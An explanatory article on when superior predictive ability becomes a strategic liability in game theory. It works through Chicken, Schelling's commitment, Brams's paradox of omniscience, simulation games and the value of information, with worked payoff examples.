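# How Superior Predictive Ability Can Become a Strategic Liability

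## Prediction and commitment in games

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each party's result depends on the other parties' choices as well as its own. Knowing what the other side is about to do usually helps, but in some games it is a handicap. In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who foresees everything loses to one with no foresight if the second driver knows about the first's ability. The second driver can hold course, confident that the first will foresee the collision and swerve.

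### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game in the technical sense consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome, with everything the player cares about already counted in, pride as well as bodily safety. With two players and a few actions each, the whole game fits into a payoff matrix. Textbooks call one player Row and the other Column. Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and the cell where the two meet gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, use this small example:

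| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Column plays Left, Row's best response is Down, which gives Row 2 rather than 0. If Column plays Right, Row's best response is Up, which gives Row 1 rather than 0. Row therefore needs some idea of what Column will do. Column doesn't need to know what Row will do, because Left gives Column a higher payoff than Right whether Row plays Up (3 rather than 2) or Down (1 rather than 0). Left is a dominant strategy, meaning an action that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other player does.

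A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. The only equilibrium of this game is Down and Left. Column plays Left whatever Row does, and Row, who can work this out from the matrix, plays Down. Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for treating equilibria as forecasts of play. If all the players believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one would do better by departing from it, so they could not all go on believing it.

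Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player settles on one action. Suppose that Row and Column each write down a 1 or a 2, and that Column pays Row a dollar if the numbers match while Row pays Column a dollar if they differ. Whichever pair of numbers comes up, the loser would rather have written the other one. The players can instead use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action and pick one at random. The game's equilibrium is for each player to write each number half the time, because neither can then gain on average by favouring one number.

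### Chicken

The matrix for Chicken, with the numbers used from here on, is as follows.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the other driver swerves, going straight yields 4 and swerving yields 3. If the other driver goes straight, swerving yields 2 and going straight yields 1. The best response is always the opposite of what the other driver does, so neither action is dominant, and the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight are pure equilibria. The outcomes in which both swerve or both go straight and crash are not equilibria, because either driver would do better by switching alone.

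There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability one half. Swerving then yields 3 or 2 with equal probability, and going straight yields 4 or 1, so both average 2.5. The drivers crash one time in four. Lowering the crash payoff below 1 would make the drivers swerve more often in the mixed equilibrium, but it would not change the two pure equilibria, which depend only on the order of the four payoffs.

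Each driver prefers a different pure equilibrium, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other, so something outside the matrix has to decide between them. Custom can do this. Myerson analyses property rights with a game closely related to Chicken, in which two people can each claim or give up a valuable asset and a fight harms both. A tradition or an arbitrator's coin toss is enough to decide who claims, because once both people expect the same outcome, neither gains by acting against it. A driver who does not want to rely on custom has another way to settle the matter.

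### Commitment

The other way is to commit, which means binding oneself in advance to an action or rule, so that one will follow it even when another choice would give a higher payoff. In the standard example, one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. If Row does this, Row can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the matrix. Column then gets 2 by swerving or 1 by crashing, so Column swerves and Row gets 4.

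The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its place in game theory. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a driver who intimidates another by going too fast to stop in time, which has the same effect as losing the wheel. An extra option can't harm someone deciding alone, who can leave it unused, but it can harm someone facing an opponent, because the opponent takes it into account. Column's only reason to go straight was that Row might still swerve, so Column loses that reason once Row cannot. Schelling had already written in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". The essay, which became a chapter of the book, also denies that intelligence or skill in debate is a general advantage in bargaining, because a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

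A commitment has to be binding. In Schelling's main example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this. If the buyer merely announces a limit of $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000, a higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000. The seller can then take $16,000 or keep the house. The forfeit must be large enough to change what the buyer would actually do, and the same is true in Chicken. If Row stakes a forfeit against swerving, it has to exceed 1, the difference between Row's payoffs above for swerving and crashing when Column goes straight. A forfeit larger than 1 makes going straight Row's dominant strategy, but with a smaller one Column can see that Row's best response to a driver who goes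 straight is still to swerve. The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling points out that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer from the bet.

A commitment works only if the other side sees and understands it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in the dark can no longer swerve and gains nothing, because the other driver can't see what happened.

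A commitment also has to reach the other side in time. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If buyer and seller each know the other's limit, the first to make an offer in those words wins, since the other can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by letter, however, an offer binds when it is signed, but the other side learns of it only on delivery. Both may sign before the other's letter arrives, in which case there is no sale. The equivalent in Chicken is that both drivers throw out their steering wheels and each gets a payoff of 1. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) discusses the pressure to commit first, where "first" refers to what each party has learned about the other rather than to clock time.

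The case of the letters also bears directly on the driver who foresees nothing. Schelling observes that a party who cannot receive messages may well have the advantage, provided the other party knows this. No letter can deter such a person from signing, so the other party can avoid a stalemate only by holding back.

### Leader and follower

Schelling describes the first commitment as a kind of first move. Game theorists speak more generally of a leader, whose choice is fixed first, and a follower, who learns or foresees that choice and makes the best response to it. The leader works out how the follower would respond to each action the leader could take, then picks the action that leads to its own highest payoff. In Chicken, the follower will go straight if the leader swerves and swerve if the leader goes straight. The leader gets 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so it goes straight.

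The follower knows more than the leader and has kept all its options, and it gets a payoff of 2. Schelling describes the follower's situation with a term from accident law, the "last clear chance". Two parties may lose the power to prevent an accident at different moments, and the one who keeps that power longer has to use it.

Now suppose both drivers choose at the same instant, with both steering wheels in place, and Row has perfect foresight of Column's choice. In an ordinary simultaneous game, neither driver's action can depend on the other's, so all four cells of the matrix are possible. With foresight, Row swerves if Column is going to go straight and goes straight if Column is going to swerve. The cells where both swerve or both crash can no longer occur, so Column is in effect choosing between going straight, for a payoff of 4, and swerving, for a payoff of 2. This is the same choice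 a leader faces when moving first, because Row's action depends on Column's but not the reverse. The political scientist Steven Brams called the result in Chicken the paradox of omniscience.

Kovařík and colleagues prove this for two-player games in general. Their motivating case is an AI agent whose source code another player can obtain and run. They call running the code simulation. They take an ordinary payoff matrix and give Row one more action, which is to simulate Column, learn exactly what Column will do (including the outcome of any randomising) and play the best response. Row also receives a bonus or a penalty for simulating. If it is a bonus, Row always simulates, and every equilibrium of the enlarged game is one in which Column leads and Row follows.

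In Chicken, it is arguably unclear whether foresight hurts Row, because either driver might have come out ahead without it. The harm is clear in the game with Up, Down, Left and Right, which without simulation has a single equilibrium where Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. Suppose that Row always simulates. If Column plays Left, Row answers with Down and Column gets 1; if Column plays Right, Row answers with Up and Column gets 2. So Column plays Right, and Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Column gives up Left, its dominant strategy, because Left is better only if Row's action doesn't depend on Column's, and a Row that simulates chooses its action in response to Column's.

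### Predicting, being known to predict, and acting on the prediction

Row's loss depends on Column's knowledge of Row's foresight and on how Row responds, as well as on the accuracy of the foresight. It is easy to mistake the effects of the first two for effects of the foresight itself.

Suppose the drivers have been playing the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each swerving half the time and averaging 2.5, and Row then acquires perfect foresight without Column suspecting it. Column still swerves half the time. Row now gets 4 when Column swerves and 2 when Column goes straight, an average of 3, and the crashes stop. Secret foresight can never make a player who uses it this way worse off, because as long as the opponent's behaviour stays the same, a best response to the opponent's actual move pays at least as much as any choice made without knowing that move.

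Row's ability to predict becomes harmful when Column knows about it, or believes in it even wrongly. If Column mistakes Row for a perfect predictor who will swerve to avoid a crash, Column goes straight. Row must then swerve to avoid the crash, and may fail to do so if unaware of this reputation. It also matters whether Column thinks Row will look or only that Row can. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, the simulated player cannot tell whether a simulation is taking place. When simulation is free and carries no bonus, an equilibrium survives in which Row goes straight without looking and Column swerves, for payoffs of 4 and 2. Column cannot do better by going straight, because Row is not looking and the two would crash. The bonus removes that equilibrium because it makes looking the better choice for Row in every case, so Column can count on Row to look.

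Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who simulates always gives the best response, and they acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. A Row who foresees Column going straight could go straight as well. This would earn Row 1 instead of 2, but if Column had known beforehand that Row would do it, Column would have swerved. Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes a player's action, from a threat, which fixes the player's reaction to what the other does. A predictor who can commit to a threat does not have to play the follower's best response. However, the threat must meet the same conditions as any other commitment. The last of these is that Column must learn of the threat before choosing, and foresight does not help Row meet it.

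## Playing Chicken against a perfect predictor

Brams first worked out the paradox of omniscience for a game between a person and a god, in papers from 1980 to 1982 and then in *Superior Beings* (1983; second edition, 2007). In the book, Brams asks how a being with powers such as omniscience would act in games against ordinary people, and whether the people could tell. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, point out that a player with a perfectly informed spy is in the same position as an omniscient god.

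### The premises

The paradox rests on three premises: Row predicts without error whether Column will swerve, Row plays the best response to that prediction, and Column knows both of these things. In Chicken, as already shown, Column then goes straight and gets 4, while Row swerves and gets 2.

In the book's chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams explains why the third premise is needed. Neither driver has a dominant strategy leading to this outcome, so it is guaranteed only if Row is omniscient and Column knows this. Brams also reports Vladimir Lefebvre's suggestion that foreknowledge has value in itself, in which case Row's loss is what Row gives up to have it. This doesn't help Row much, because if Row enjoyed knowing the future, the payoff of 2 would already reflect that.

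### How many games have this problem

Brams looked for the paradox among the simplest games, in which two players each have two actions and strictly rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). There are 78 such games, counting those that differ only in the names of the players or actions as the same. The paradox occurs in Chicken and five others. All six have two pure equilibria, one best for Row and the other best for Column, and the paradox is that Column gets its favourite.

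This count compares Row's result with Column's, not with what Row would have got without foresight. One of the six is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Row foresees that Column will go to Column's favourite event and goes there too, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 4. But without foresight, the two might have gone to different events, and in the mixed equilibrium (taking the ranks as payoffs) each would average only 2.5.

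Brams also mentions two games that are not included in the count because Column gets its second-best outcome rather than its best. The following matrix shows one of them, in which foresight hurts Row more than it does in Chicken.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Down** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Left is Column's dominant strategy, so without foresight Row plays Down and gets 4. If Column knows that Row will foresee its choice, it expects Row to answer Left with Down, which gives Column 2, and Right with Up, which gives Column 3. Column therefore plays Right, and Row gets 2 instead of 4. Both players would prefer Up and Left to this outcome, but they can't reach it because Row will play Down if it foresees Left.

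### Imperfect predictors

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and in Chicken a wrong forecast can cause a crash. Keep the payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, but let a crash be worth −C to each driver, where C can be as large as one likes. Suppose that Row forecasts Column's move correctly with probability p, whichever move it is, and always acts on the forecast. Column's expected payoffs are then

- going straight: 4p − C(1 − p)
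- swerving: 2p + 3(1 − p)

Going straight is better for Column if p is greater than (C + 3)/(C + 5). If the forecast is right, going straight gets Column 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2, and if it is wrong, Column gets −C instead of 3, a loss of C + 3. Brams and Kilgour's general formula for games with a fallible predictor gives the same threshold. The worse the crash, the more accurate Row has to be before Column can expect to gain by exploiting that accuracy.

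| Payoff from a crash | Accuracy above which Column should go straight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.60 |
| −5 | 0.80 |
| −15 | 0.90 |
| −95 | 0.98 |
| −995 | 0.998 |

The first line is the original matrix, where a crash is only slightly worse than swerving alone, and any predictor more accurate than a coin toss can be exploited. When the crash payoff is −95, Column is better off swerving if Row makes more than one mistake in fifty.

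Row's payoff drops when its accuracy crosses the threshold. Suppose a crash is worth −95 and Row predicts correctly 97% of the time. Column swerves, so Row gets 4 when the forecast is right and 3 when it is wrong, an average of 3.97. If Row improves to 99%, Column goes straight. Row then gets 2 when the forecast is right and crashes when it is wrong, an average of 1.03. Even with perfect accuracy, Row would get only 2. Row would therefore do better if it were slightly less accurate, provided Column knew about it.

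The drop to 1.03 assumes that Row keeps trusting its forecasts. If Row knew Column's payoffs, it could work out that Column would go straight. Row could then ignore the occasional forecast of a swerve and swerve every time. That would end the crashes and raise Row's payoff to 2, still far short of 3.97.

Even if Row has a good overall record of predictions, it may not be safe for Column to go straight. If 98 out of 100 drivers swerve, a forecaster who always predicts a swerve will be right 98% of the time and will crash into every driver who goes straight. Column needs to know how often Row recognises the drivers who don't swerve, and there may not have been many of them.

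### Where the premises can fail

Row forecasts what Column will actually do, so if Column fully intends to go straight but would swerve at the last second, Row goes straight and Column gets 2. If Column were certain of the premises, it would have no reason to swerve, because Row would be sure to get out of the way, but if it has doubts, it might. Suppose that Column is 95% sure the premises hold and thinks that the other car will go straight if they don't. With a crash at −95, going straight is then worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 95, or −0.95, while swerving is worth 2. Column therefore does better to swerve, even though it is fairly confident that it faces a perfect predictor.

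Row may also have committed first, for example by visibly throwing out its steering wheel. Row will then go straight whatever it foresees, so the second premise no longer holds and Column swerves. Foresight plays no part in this, since a driver without it could have done the same.

The last possibility is that Column doesn't know what Row can do. Secret foresight helps Row in Chicken, so Row has a motive to hide it, and Column may have trouble finding out by playing. A driver who swerves and gets 2 might be a perfect predictor or might just be timid. *Superior Beings* emphasizes that in a significant number of games, the superior being can do no better than an ordinary player in the same position, so the person can't tell which they are facing. Brams adds that in some games it may be rational for the being to act arbitrarily, which makes it even harder to identify. Column therefore has to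 learn about Row's foresight outside the game, such as from Row's record in games where foresight shows or by examining how Row works.

### When both drivers predict perfectly

Now suppose Column can also foresee Row's choice. Each driver responds to a correct forecast of the other, so the outcome must be one of Chicken's two pure equilibria. Either equilibrium is self-consistent, since drivers who both foresee it will bring it about. But neither driver can choose which one occurs, because each driver's action now depends on the other's.

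If two identical predictors reason in the same way from the same facts, they will make the same move, but the drivers make different moves in both self-consistent outcomes. Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that ideal reasoners in a symmetric game should expect to reach the same answer, so they should compare only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike and pick the best. He called this superrationality. In Chicken, it means that both drivers swerve and get 3.

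Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, shows that this answer fails under a stricter notion of perfect prediction. Fourny assumes that the players forecast each other correctly and act rationally, and that both would still hold if either player had chosen differently. These assumptions rule out outcomes in rounds. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee at least 2 by swerving, so neither would knowingly drive into a crash for 1, and the first round rules out the crash. Once a crash is impossible, going straight guarantees 4, and no driver would knowingly accept less. None of the three remaining outcomes gives both drivers 4, so the second round rules out all of them. Both swerving fails because each driver can reason that if they had gone straight, the other would have foreseen it and swerved.

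Fourny concludes that Chicken has no outcome compatible with the assumptions. Many other games have one, and Fourny proves that in those games it is unique and no other outcome is better for both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, the same procedure leaves only mutual cooperation. Of 12 million games with three actions per player, about 9 million had a compatible outcome.

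The trouble in Chicken arises because the drivers choose at the same time. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, study games in which the players move in turn, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. They prove that mutual perfect prediction then always gives exactly one result, and again no other outcome is better for both. In one example, Peter can refuse to deal with Mary, which gives each of them 0, or trust her. If he trusts her, Mary can keep the bargain, for 1 each, or cheat, for 2 to her and −1 to him. On the usual analysis Mary would cheat, so Peter refuses. But if Mary assumes that Peter would have foreseen any cheating, she can't expect to get the 2, because he would have refused to deal with her. She keeps the bargain and they get 1 each.

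The same reasoning settles Chicken when the drivers take turns. Suppose Row moves first. Row would not go straight if it foresaw a crash, because swerving guarantees a payoff of at least 2. This rules out a crash, so Row goes straight for a payoff of 4 and Column swerves. Whoever moves first wins, even though both drivers foresee everything.

### The theory of moves

Brams's own solution was to change the rules of play. In ordinary Chicken each driver chooses once, but in what Brams later named the theory of moves, the two choices only determine a starting cell. Either player may then switch, the other may switch in response, and they alternate until the player whose turn it is prefers to stay. The players receive the payoffs of the cell where they stop.

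Suppose Column has gone straight and Row has swerved, giving Column 4 and Row 2. Row can switch to going straight, which leaves both with 1. Column's best response is then to swerve for 2, and Row, who now gets 4, keeps going straight. A far-sighted Column anticipates this possibility and does better by swerving before Row moves, so that both swerve. Neither driver gains by leaving this outcome. If Row went straight, Column would do the same, Row would have to back down, and Row would finish with 2 instead of 3. Brams and Donald Wittman called such an outcome a nonmyopic equilibrium. Row's omniscience is no longer a handicap here, since each driver gets 3.

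In the other five games with the paradox, the process can end in either of two outcomes, one best for each player, and the theory does not determine which. Row is no longer certain to do worse, but the players don't reach a compromise either. In some games, moves and countermoves don't help. Brams calls this the second paradox of omniscience and counts six games in which it can occur.

The theory has had a mixed reception. Stone (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of Game Theory in International Relations*, called it "fundamentally flawed". Stone reworked several of its published applications to international politics and argued that they were strained and that ordinary game-theoretic models fitted the same stories better. Brams (2001), in *Response to Randall Stone*, replied that Stone had seriously misunderstood the theory and was trying to restore an orthodoxy. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory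 and omniscience*, argued that Brams had not resolved the paradox for normal games, which are those described by a payoff matrix. Jordan argued that omniscience is an asset in some games and a liability in others, and that other divine attributes can also be liabilities.

Jordan seems to be right about Chicken itself. The drivers in the theory of moves are playing a different game, and Brams acknowledges in the preface to the second edition of *Superior Beings* that the book's game theory is nonstandard. The theory's rules also suit some conflicts better than others. Row's threat works by passing through the cell where both go straight. For two cars, that cell is the collision, and neither driver can move on from it to a better one. In a dispute between governments, it might mean a few days of mutual escalation from which either side can still retreat, so Brams's argument is stronger there.

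### Games in which prediction helps both sides

Brams and Kilgour found an effect of prediction that is almost the opposite of the paradox. They again looked at games in which each player has two actions and strictly ranks the outcomes, and set aside the 21 of the 78 that have an outcome best for both players. In eight of the remaining 57, a sufficiently accurate predictor leads the players to an outcome that each ranks best or second best, and that would not be stable without prediction. Five of the eight have no pure equilibrium. The other three have a single pure equilibrium, which is worse for both players than the cooperative outcome. With ranks as payoffs, the predictor must be right more than half the time in the first group and more than three quarters of the time in the second. None of the eight is among the six games that have the paradox, and the predictor never ranks the resulting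 outcome lower than the other player does.

Their main example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. American officials narrowed their options to a naval blockade and an air strike. The Soviet Union could withdraw the missiles or keep them. Many writers have treated the crisis as a game of Chicken, but Brams and Kilgour propose the following matrix, with the American payoff first.

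| | Soviet Union withdraws | Soviet Union keeps missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **US blockades** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US strikes** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, because in every cell one side would rather switch. Suppose the United States is a predictor and the Soviet Union knows it. The Soviet Union then withdraws. If it decides to keep the missiles, the United States will probably foresee this and strike, which is the worst Soviet outcome. If it decides to withdraw, the United States will probably foresee that and stay with the blockade, and both get 3.

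This matrix has the same Soviet payoffs as Chicken, but different American ones. In Chicken, if the Soviet Union keeps its missiles, the best American response is to give way, so American foresight would have encouraged the Soviet Union to keep them. Here the best response is to strike. In the other seven games too, the predicted player's favourite outcome depends on the predictor failing to react, and the predictor's best response leaves the predicted player with a bad outcome instead.

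A worse disaster also lowers the accuracy required, whereas in Chicken it raises it. If an air strike is worth −C to the Soviet Union instead of 1, withdrawing is its better choice as soon as American accuracy exceeds 2/(C + 5). For C = 95 this threshold is 0.02, compared with 0.98 in Chicken. The thresholds move in opposite directions because Column in Chicken has to bet that the predictor won't make a mistake, while the Soviet Union could gain by keeping the missiles only if the predictor did make one.

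Much therefore depends on whether the United States really preferred striking to giving way. Brams and Kilgour rely on statements by the people involved. President Kennedy offered to lift the blockade and promise not to invade if the Soviets removed the missiles, which suggests that he preferred a compromise to a strike in that case. Robert Kennedy, his brother and adviser, wrote, "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them". This statement supports the new matrix, but a government playing Chicken would also want its opponent to believe it. Brams and Kilgour also mention later disclosures that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and would have used them against an invasion. A strike that led to their use would have been the worst American outcome, as in Chicken.

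The evidence that prediction decided the outcome is weaker. Brams and Kilgour write that Kennedy chose the blockade after "predicting, or at least hoping" that it would be enough. The model also has the two sides choose independently, but the Soviet Union made its decision after seeing the blockade. Brams had earlier used the theory of moves to explain the leaders' choices in an article for Plus Magazine, so he has given at least two explanations of the crisis. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one third and one half, so he could not foresee the Soviet reply with much confidence.

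## When the ability to predict helps and when it hurts

Free information never hurts someone whose results don't depend on other people's choices. Suppose a fruit grower has to decide whether to cover the trees tonight, and the chance of frost is 30%. Covering them gives a payoff of 6 whatever the weather. Leaving them uncovered gives 10 without frost and 0 with it. Without a forecast, the grower's best choice is to leave them uncovered, for an average of 7. With a perfect forecast, the grower covers them only when frost is coming, and the average rises to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10, or 8.8.

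### The lone decision-maker

The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, names two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Let e stand for a possible finding, P(e) for its probability, and U(a | e) for the expected payoff of act a if the finding is e. The proof compares two quantities:

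- deciding without looking: the maximum, over all acts a, of Σ P(e) × U(a | e)
- looking first: Σ P(e) × (the maximum, over all acts a, of U(a | e))

The decision-maker must choose one act for all findings in the first line but can choose a different act for each finding in the second. They can still choose the same act every time, so the second quantity can't be smaller than the first, and it is larger if some finding would make another act better.

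This holds even when the forecast is imperfect. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) explains a result that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s: one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when someone could imitate the second by garbling the signals from the first. Adding random errors to a weather forecast can therefore never make it more useful to the grower.

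Good's proof assumes that looking is free, that the grower revises probabilities in the standard way, and that looking does not affect the frost. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion, as usually stated, "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions to explain why.

In a game, the step that fails is using the same P(e) in both lines. The chance of frost doesn't depend on whether the grower has read the forecast. But if e is Column's action, and Column knows whether Row will look, P(e) can change when Row starts looking. In the earlier game with Up, Down, Left and Right, Row's payoff fell from 2 to 1 because Column knew Row would look and switched from Left to Right. The 1976 paper *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* describes the problem in similar terms: when a player investigates one part of the environment, the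 competitors, who are also part of it, may change.

### What the other players know

In *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (2003), Lehrer and Rosenberg credit Jack Hirshleifer with observing in 1971 that more information can leave an economic agent no better off. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (1997), Bassan, Gossner and colleagues give examples in which information benefits both players, benefits only the player who receives it, benefits only the player who doesn't, or hurts both.

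Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to how people usually conclude that information can hurt a player. They compare the equilibrium of a game in which everyone knows that the player is uninformed with that of a game in which everyone knows that the player is informed. The two games differ in what the other players know as well as in what that player knows. Neyman puts both situations in one larger game and shows that a player can't be worse off there when only that player's information improves.

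For example, in the game with Up, Down, Left and Right, suppose Column believes that Row has foresight with probability q. Right is better for Column by 1 if Row has foresight, and Left is better by 1 if Row doesn't. Column therefore plays Left if q is below one half and Right if q is above it. Row can work this out even without foresight, and plays Down against Left and Up against Right. So Row gets 2 when q is below one half and 1 when q is above it, with or without foresight.

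As in Chicken, Column's belief causes the damage, not the foresight itself. Neyman's theorem therefore offers little reassurance to a player who can't acquire foresight without others finding out, because q then rises with the ability.

People seem to understand this well enough to turn information down. In an experiment reported in *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025), paired participants saw two games, and each chose whether to learn for free which one they were playing. Their partner was told of this choice before play began. The players' interests coincided in both games, conflicted in both, or coincided in one and conflicted in the other. Participants recognised that declining the information could lead their partner to cooperate more, and they declined it roughly as the theory of rational play predicts.

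An outsider can use the same effect. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990), Kamien, Tauman and Zamir imagine a "maven" who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. By choosing what to tell the players, the maven can make certain outcomes the game's only equilibrium. Kamien and colleagues call the set of these outcomes the inducible set, and they give a formula for calculating the value of the maven's information from it. The information is valuable to the maven because it gives some control over what the players do.

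In some games, more information is good for everyone. A later paper by Bassan's group, *Positive value of information in games* (2003), considers games in which one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach when they have the information. That combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. Conversely, the paper proves that whenever the possible payoffs force some trade-off between the players, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information.

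Being well informed about the world can also make a rival harder to predict. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) studies global games, in which players receive imprecise private signals about underlying conditions, such as the state of an economy, before they act. In some of these games, the better-informed player gets a lower payoff than the rival in the only equilibrium. That player knows more about the conditions but may be less sure what the rival will do. Row's problem in Chicken is different, because a perfect predictor has no uncertainty about the rival.

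### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Extra information can't hurt the player who receives it in such a game, even if the opponent knows about it. Lehrer and Rosenberg explain that information only adds to a player's strategies. An informed player can still act as if ignorant, and in a zero-sum game the old equilibrium strategy guarantees the old payoff against anything the opponent does.

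The game with Up, Down, Left and Right has no such guarantee. Row's payoff of 2 depended on Column playing Left. The most Row can guarantee itself, whatever Column plays, is an average payoff of two thirds, by playing Up two thirds of the time. So Row can't protect the 2 by ignoring what it foresees, unless Column knows that Row will ignore it.

More information gives a player more strategies, and *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) proves the converse, that any increase in a player's strategies can be represented as an increase in information. Schelling's warning that an extra option can harm someone facing an opponent therefore applies to extra knowledge too.

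Lehrer and Rosenberg give an example in which it matters who else gets the information. A fair coin decides which of two games Row and Column will play. In both games Column pays Row 1 if they play Up and Left. In the second game Column also pays 1 if they play Down and Right. Column pays nothing otherwise.

| Who knows which game it is | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 1/3 |
| Both players | 1/4 |
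| Row only | 1/2 |

If both players know which game they are playing, Column plays Right in the first game and Row gets nothing. If only Row knows, Row can play Up in the first game and Down in the second, and earn an average of one half whatever Column does. Row therefore benefits from knowing privately, even if Column is aware that Row knows, but is hurt by a public announcement.

The same holds for foresight of the opponent's action. Kovařík and colleagues consider a game in which both players pick a whole number from 1 to N. Column pays Row 1 if the numbers match, and Row pays Column 1 if they don't. Without foresight, Row wins one time in ten when N = 10 and averages −0.8. If Row can foresee Column's number for free, Row wins every time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game the option to simulate, at any price, never makes the simulator worse off or the simulated player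 better off.

Bassan and colleagues add that the rule for zero-sum games holds only if the players have common beliefs. Even small departures from common beliefs, or from strictly opposed interests, can give a player reason to refuse information. Most real conflicts are at least a little different from zero-sum games, since there is usually some outcome both sides want to avoid.

### Quantities and prices

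In a simple example, two firms sell the same product and decide at the same time how much to make. If they produce q1 and q2, the product sells at a price of 12 − q1 − q2, and production costs nothing. The first firm earns q1 × (12 − q1 − q2), which is highest when q1 is half of 12 − q2. Likewise, the second firm earns the most when q2 is half of 12 − q1. Both conditions hold when each firm produces 4, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

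Now suppose the first firm can foresee the second firm's output, and the second firm knows this. The second firm can count on the first to produce half of 12 − q2, which leaves a price of (12 − q2)/2. The second firm earns q2 × (12 − q2)/2, which is highest at q2 = 6. The first firm foresees this and produces 3. The price falls to 3, the second firm earns 18, and the firm with foresight earns 9. Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this leader and follower arrangement in 1934, and economists call the leader, here the second firm, a Stackelberg leader.

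If the first firm's foresight were secret, the second firm would still produce 4. The first firm would foresee this and also produce 4, so it would earn 16 as before. A false reputation for foresight hurts both firms. Suppose the second firm produces 6 because it believes the first will foresee this, but the first expects the second to produce 4 and so produces 4 itself. The price then drops to 2, and the first firm earns 8 and the second 12.

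Information about market conditions can also help or hurt when firms compete on quantity. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002), in *The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly*, derive conditions under which public information has positive value and others under which it has negative value.

The ability to predict can help rather than hurt when firms compete on price. Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and the number of units each sells is 4 minus its own price plus the other shop's price. Again there are no costs. Each shop's best price is half the sum of 4 and its rival's price, so in equilibrium both charge 4, sell 4 units and earn 16. If the first shop is known to foresee the second shop's price, the second shop can raise its price knowing that the first will raise its own as well. The second shop charges 6, and the first charges 5. The second shop then sells 3 units and earns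 18, while the shop with foresight sells 5 units and earns 25.

In both markets, the player without foresight takes advantage of the other's predictable response. In the first, it produces more, which lowers the price for both firms, and in the second, it charges more, which sends customers to the other shop.

In general, if Column knows that Row can foresee Column's move, and Row always plays its best response, the outcome is the one Column would choose as leader. Foresight helps Row if that outcome is better for Row than the equilibrium without foresight, and hurts Row if it is worse. If Row has a dominant strategy, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row plays it whatever it foresees, so foresight makes no difference.

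Column, on the other hand, can't lose if the old equilibrium was in pure strategies and Row had a single best response to Column's action in it. Column can repeat that action, and Row will respond as before. Column can lose only if it had been relying on being unpredictable, as it was in the game of guessing a number.

### Paying to simulate

Predicting another player usually takes resources, and a player can often choose whether to do it. In Kovařík and colleagues' simulation games, Row chooses whether to simulate Column, and simulating reduces Row's payoff by c. If Row simulates and Column's action is b, Row plays its best response to b and gets the resulting payoff minus c. Column gets its own payoff from that pair of actions.

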